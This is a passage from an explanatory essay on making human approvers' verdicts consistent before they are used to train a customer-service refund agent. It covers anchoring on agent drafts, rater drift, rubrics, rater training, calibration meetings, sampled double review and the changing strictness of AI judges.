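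GPT-4 also appeared more accurate when workers had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score was 0.79 against their labels, compared with 0.47 against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions. Workers passed simple comprehension checks about as often in both conditions, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the kind of inattention that Anthropic found among people answering permission requests. The task was subjective, and experienced managers might resist suggestions better. But a manager who approves drafts always sees the agent's answer before deciding.

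Managers can agree more while their shared standard gets worse. Suppose managers A, B and C would choose goodwill payments of $60, $50 and $40, and the company thinks $50 is right. The agent proposes $60, and each manager moves three quarters of the way toward that figure. They now choose $60, $57.50 and $55. The range has shrunk from $20 to $5, but the average is now $7.50 too high.

The effect of retraining depends on whether the managers have changed their minds. If they still privately prefer their original figures, an agent retrained on their average will propose $57.50, then about $55.60, and gradually return to $50. If each manager now believes in the figure they last chose, the average stays at $57.50. After another round the managers are only $1.25 apart, and their verdicts contain nothing that would move the agent back to $50.

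No study here followed managers through such a loop, and there is evidence that people can also become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters compared two anonymous answers and could vote that both were bad. For 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became stricter too, so newcomers don't explain the whole rise. Yet when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often as before. Comparing two drafts may therefore be a more stable test than asking for approval.

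Drift in raters' judgment, in either direction, can distort a before-and-after test. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas, adjusted the system to their ratings, and asked them to rate a new selection some weeks later. The average score rose by 0.29 points out of 10. But each researcher had also rated one unchanged idea both times, and its average score rose by 0.44. After correcting for this, Zhang, Wang and Chen found no improvement. The correction was imprecise because each person rated only one idea twice, and the rise of 0.44 could be due to chance.

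If the refund desk puts old drafts back in the queue to check for drift, some should have the agent's habits, such as long apologies, and others should not. If A starts approving more of both kinds, A has probably become more lenient. If the increase is only in drafts with long apologies, A has probably come to accept the agent's style.

If manager C has spent a year reading the agent's drafts, C's verdicts may be easy to predict even when engineers hold them out of training. A manager who has never worked with the agent would make a better test. Alternatively, the company could ask C to decide what the customer should get before showing C the draft.

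## Making approvers' decisions more consistent

If C decides what the customer should get before reading the agent's draft, the draft can't influence that decision, but A and B may still decide differently. A company can reduce such differences in several ways before the verdicts enter the training data. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from studies of people who rate employees, grant proposals or student work, and some methods have much better support than others.

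### Criteria scored one at a time

Instead of asking for one overall verdict, the company could give its managers a rubric, a written list of criteria to judge separately. For refund replies, it might read:

- The amount is what the policy allows for this product and date.
- The reply doesn't admit fault for damage that nobody has examined.
- The reply answers every question the customer asked.

Managers answer yes or no to each criterion, and the draft passes if all the answers are yes. If managers A and C disagree about 40 drafts and 30 of those disagreements concern the third criterion, the company knows to rewrite that criterion.

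AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, which covers approving changes to agents, warns that checkpoints without stated criteria produce inconsistent decisions. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement about which posts were hateful.

Still, people can disagree widely about how to apply a list of criteria. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* describes a form for scoring how well trainee doctors teach. The intraclass correlation between raters was 0.04 before training with the form and 0.64 afterward. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers, also found that written benchmarks weren't enough for some raters, and suggests letting them discuss examples.

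Even when a form has a separate box for each criterion, a manager's judgment of one can affect their judgment of another. A manager who likes a reply's tone may check the amount less carefully, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli measured halo in AI models that scored essays on five criteria, defining it as the correlation between criteria that the essays' quality didn't explain. Asking for each criterion in a separate request cut the median from 0.31 to 0.16. Trained human raters scoring the same essays showed at least as much halo as most of the models. Managers could try something similar by checking the amounts in a whole batch of drafts before judging the wording, though the experiment didn't test this on people.

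### Practice on shared examples

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a common standard by having them practice on the same cases. At the refund desk, a trainer would explain each criterion with examples of good and bad replies. The managers would then judge ten drafts on their own, compare their answers with those the policy's owner had prepared, and discuss the differences.

Training raters makes their ratings more accurate, according to two meta-analyses cited in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). Trained raters were more accurate than untrained raters by an average of 0.83 standard deviations in the first, from 1994, and 0.50 in the second, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than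 80% of untrained raters by the older estimate and 69% by the newer one. The newer analysis includes over four times as many studies, so a company should probably plan on the smaller effect.

"Accuracy" in this research means closeness to experts' ratings, so the training can only be as good as the answers the policy's owner prepares. Roch and colleagues also found that Borman's differential accuracy, which measures whether a rater's scores go up and down with the experts' scores, was among the kinds of accuracy that improved most. A rater can do well on this measure while being much too strict, so the retailer should also check whether A's and C's approval rates on comparable drafts have moved closer together.

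Simply warning people about common rating errors is less reliable. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that such training reduces the errors it describes but can make ratings less accurate. If a trainer only told C to be less harsh, C might approve more drafts without getting better at judging which ones deserve approval.

Even very short training can help. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about a nine-point scale for grant proposals. The professors then matched four descriptions to scores. Those who watched the video chose the right score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, and their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was 0.89 instead of 0.61. Novices benefited, and so did experienced reviewers, who had served on an average of 19 panels. But the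 professors had to recall the scale and didn't review actual proposals, and Sattler and colleagues call their results a best case.

Training helps less when people already agree. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes an experiment in which eight surgeons used a checklist to judge a video of someone tying a simple knot. Reliability was 0.80 without training and 0.71 with it, though the training only warned about errors, which may also explain the result. The refund desk could therefore skip the easy cases and practice on late returns.

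### Deciding alone, then meeting

Managers who discuss a draft should each record a verdict first. *Compromising improves forecasting* explains that this keeps their errors independent, so the errors can cancel out.

Suppose three managers estimate the right goodwill payment, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of $12. The error of their average has a standard deviation of about $6.90. If B and C see A's figure first and each move halfway toward it, the gaps between the three figures halve, so the managers seem to agree more. But the standard deviation of their average's error rises to about $8.50, because A's error now counts four times as much as B's or C's.

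Discussion also lets C tell the others about a policy announcement they missed. Many companies hold calibration meetings, in which managers compare their ratings of employees and adjust some of them. *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* examines these meetings at a large multinational, where the committees changed 25% of ratings. They lowered ratings more often than they raised them, and by larger amounts. They tended to lower ratings given by lenient supervisors and raise those given by strict ones, which made supervisors more consistent. Supervisors also learned from the changes what the organization expected.

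As a side effect, more ratings ended up near the middle of the scale. A yes-or-no verdict has no middle, but if managers also scored drafts from 1 to 5, the same clustering would give a reward model less information about how an excellent reply differs from an adequate one.

Meetings can also create agreement only among the people who attend them. According to *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, earlier studies found that discussion makes reviewers within a group agree more, but doesn't bring separate groups discussing the same work closer together, and often moves them further apart. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* likewise cites research in which panel discussions reduced disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. If the chat team and the letters team meet separately, each may develop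 its own standard. Swapping a few members between meetings, or giving both teams the same test drafts, would help show whether this is happening.

Discussion may also change few decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Approvers at a refund desk who discussed every draft would probably spend much of their time confirming decisions they had already made.

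### Precedents and reasons

If A and C still disagree after talking, someone has to decide. The company can name a person for each subject, such as the policy's owner for amounts and a lawyer for admissions of fault. It should also name a deputy for when that person is away.

That person's decisions are more useful if the company keeps them as precedents for managers to look up. For the late coat, the company might record that the customer got a refund because the coat was unworn and only three days late. Without the reason, the next manager wouldn't know whether the refund depended on the short delay or on the customer's ten years of loyalty.

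There seems to be little direct evidence on precedents. The nearest example is *Does the Medium Matter?*, in which five teachers learned to score medical students' reflective writing. They scored samples independently, met to resolve differences, and added clarifications to a shared document. They stopped after 22 samples and three meetings, when their intraclass correlation reached 0.80. The study had no comparison group, so the practice may have helped more than the document did.

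Managers should also give a reason for every rejection, ideally by marking the criterion that failed and the sentence responsible. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) gives examples from IBM, where annotators wrote test conversations for chatbots that answer from documents, and reviewers left comments such as "Rejected because there are no edits at all." The annotator can act on a comment like this, and the people who write the guidelines can count how often the problem comes up.

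The study's main subject was how annotators communicate with the people who write their instructions. Seven annotators worked at IBM and could message or meet the researchers directly. Another 40 worked through an outside company, and their questions and feedback passed through a representative. In a pilot, both groups made the same mistake of writing conversations that were too easy for the chatbot. The researchers then explained the problem to both groups, with these results:

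| | Direct contact | Through a representative |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions per conversation | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Average answers the annotator had to correct | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages used | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| Conversations accepted in review | 87% | 69% |

More corrected answers meant a harder test for the chatbot, which was the aim. The outside company had rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations before this review, so the difference in acceptance was probably larger originally.

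Rosenthal and colleagues used questions from the IBM annotators to improve the instructions for both groups, because the outside annotators never commented on the training materials. The outside group produced more conversations, about 5,000 to IBM's 1,500, and the researchers found its work more diverse.

Direct contact may not be the only cause of the gap in quality. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour and the others per accepted conversation. The IBM group was also more experienced, and its members did the reviewing, so they may have favored their own group's work. The study didn't measure whether direct contact made annotators agree more. Even so, it suggests that the refund desk could improve at little expense by letting managers ask the policy's owner questions directly and sending the answers to everyone.

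### A budget for second reviews

To find out whether any of this is working, the company needs some double review. Suppose A, B and C share 1,000 drafts a month, and software picks 100 at random for a second manager, who doesn't see the first verdict. With the error rates from the earlier Dawid–Skene example, a typical month would look like this:

| Managers | Drafts both review | Disputed drafts |
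|---|---|---|
| A and B | 33 | A alone approves 8, B alone approves 2 |
| A and C | 34 | A alone approves 15, C alone approves 1 |
| B and C | 33 | B alone approves 9, C alone approves 2 |

The managers disagree about 37 of the 100 drafts. Because the sample is random, the company can estimate that another manager would have reversed about 370 of the month's 1,000 verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 280 to 460. If a team leader had picked awkward drafts for second review, the estimate would be too high.

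One month is enough to show that C is stricter than A. If they were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would happen about once in 2,000 months. The 8 to 2 split between A and B is less convincing, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 11% of the time. After three months, the expected split between them is about 25 to 5, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

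The counts can't show who is right, so the person in charge of the policy has to settle the disputes. With these error rates, about half of the 15 drafts that A approved and C rejected are acceptable. Telling A or C to decide more like the other would therefore fix some mistakes and create others.

If a review takes four minutes and settling a dispute takes ten, the second reviews take 400 minutes a month and the disputes take 370, or about 13 hours. The 1,000 original reviews take 67 hours, so the program adds 19% to the workload. Reviewing every draft twice would add about 128 hours. Customers don't have to wait, because the first verdict can take effect immediately.

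The disputes also show where the written policy needs work. Suppose the policy already covers 17 of them, so somebody misapplied it. Those drafts can go into the next practice session. Another 6 belong to one department, such as legal, and the company can send similar drafts there in future. The policy doesn't cover the other 14, and 8 of these involve loyal customers who returned something a few days late. The policy's owner could add "Customers of five years or more may return unworn clothes up to seven days late," with the coat as an example.

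Engineers then have to find earlier verdicts that contradict the new sentence and correct or remove them, or the agent will keep learning from the old disagreement. The company can check later samples to see whether the sentence helped, but it shouldn't judge too soon. If disputes of this kind fell from eight one month to three the next, a change at least that large would happen by luck about 23% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

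### One AI judge for every draft

The company could avoid differences between managers by having one AI model judge every draft against the rubric, but the decisions would then depend on how severe that model is. In Sunkavalli's audit of AI essay graders, which registered its main hypotheses before collecting data, the models' severity differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. On a second set of essays, in English, the spread in the models' average scores was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with a difference of about 1% between two trained human raters.

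This matters a great deal when a score decides whether something passes. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and tested Amazon's Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap models. It failed 56% of all the essays when the human score was a pass. After an adjustment based on 100 human-scored essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. The human scores came from practice websites and contained errors. But on English essays with two trained raters, the typical unadjusted model wrongly failed 66%, while the second rater wrongly failed 4%.

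The judge can also change without the company doing anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5, so a company can't predict the direction of the next change from the last one. Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study. Rewording the rubric's English instructions also changed the models' order of strictness, though rewording the Portuguese ones left it nearly the same.

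Newer models may judge better than these, but a company can cheaply check whichever one it uses. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. The whole audit took 110,571 requests to the models and cost about $460.

The refund desk's second reviews would supply suitable test drafts, with verdicts that a responsible person has settled. Suppose the company runs 100 of them through the judge after an update, and the new version rejects 10 drafts that the old one approved and approves 2 that the old one rejected. If both versions were equally strict, a split this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The company should then recalibrate the judge before using its verdicts for training, or the agent will start learning a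 stricter standard that nobody chose.

### When consistency hides a mistake

A consistent process may repeat the same error in every decision. For example, only C noticed the new policy of cash refunds for damaged goods. If the rubric still allows store credit, an AI judge that follows it will approve every draft that offers store credit. The three managers will disagree about those drafts, which could alert the company to the problem.

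The chance of finding a shared mistake depends on the second reviews. If 30 of the month's 1,000 drafts offer store credit for damaged goods, the review budget gives the company an 87% chance of catching at least one dispute between C and a colleague. If the AI judge does all the first reviews and the managers do only the 100 second reviews, the chance is 64%. If the company drops the human reviews, the chance is zero. A shared mistake is easy to correct because the company can change one sentence instead of retraining three people, but this helps little if nobody is left to find the mistake.

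A strict process can also suppress disagreement that the company should hear. C may know something about a customer that the rubric leaves out. The calibration committees at the multinational made some allowance for this. They were less likely to change an employee's rating when the employee was further from them in the hierarchy, where the supervisor probably knew more than they did.

The retailer could collect both consistent verdicts and honest opinions by having the form ask managers whether a draft follows the current policy and, separately, whether they think the policy gives the wrong result. Engineers would train the agent on the first answer and send the second to the policy's owner. The first question also needs a third option, "not covered by the policy", for cases like the coat, which no policy covered until the owner wrote one. Otherwise, engineers would train the agent on a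 forced yes or no.
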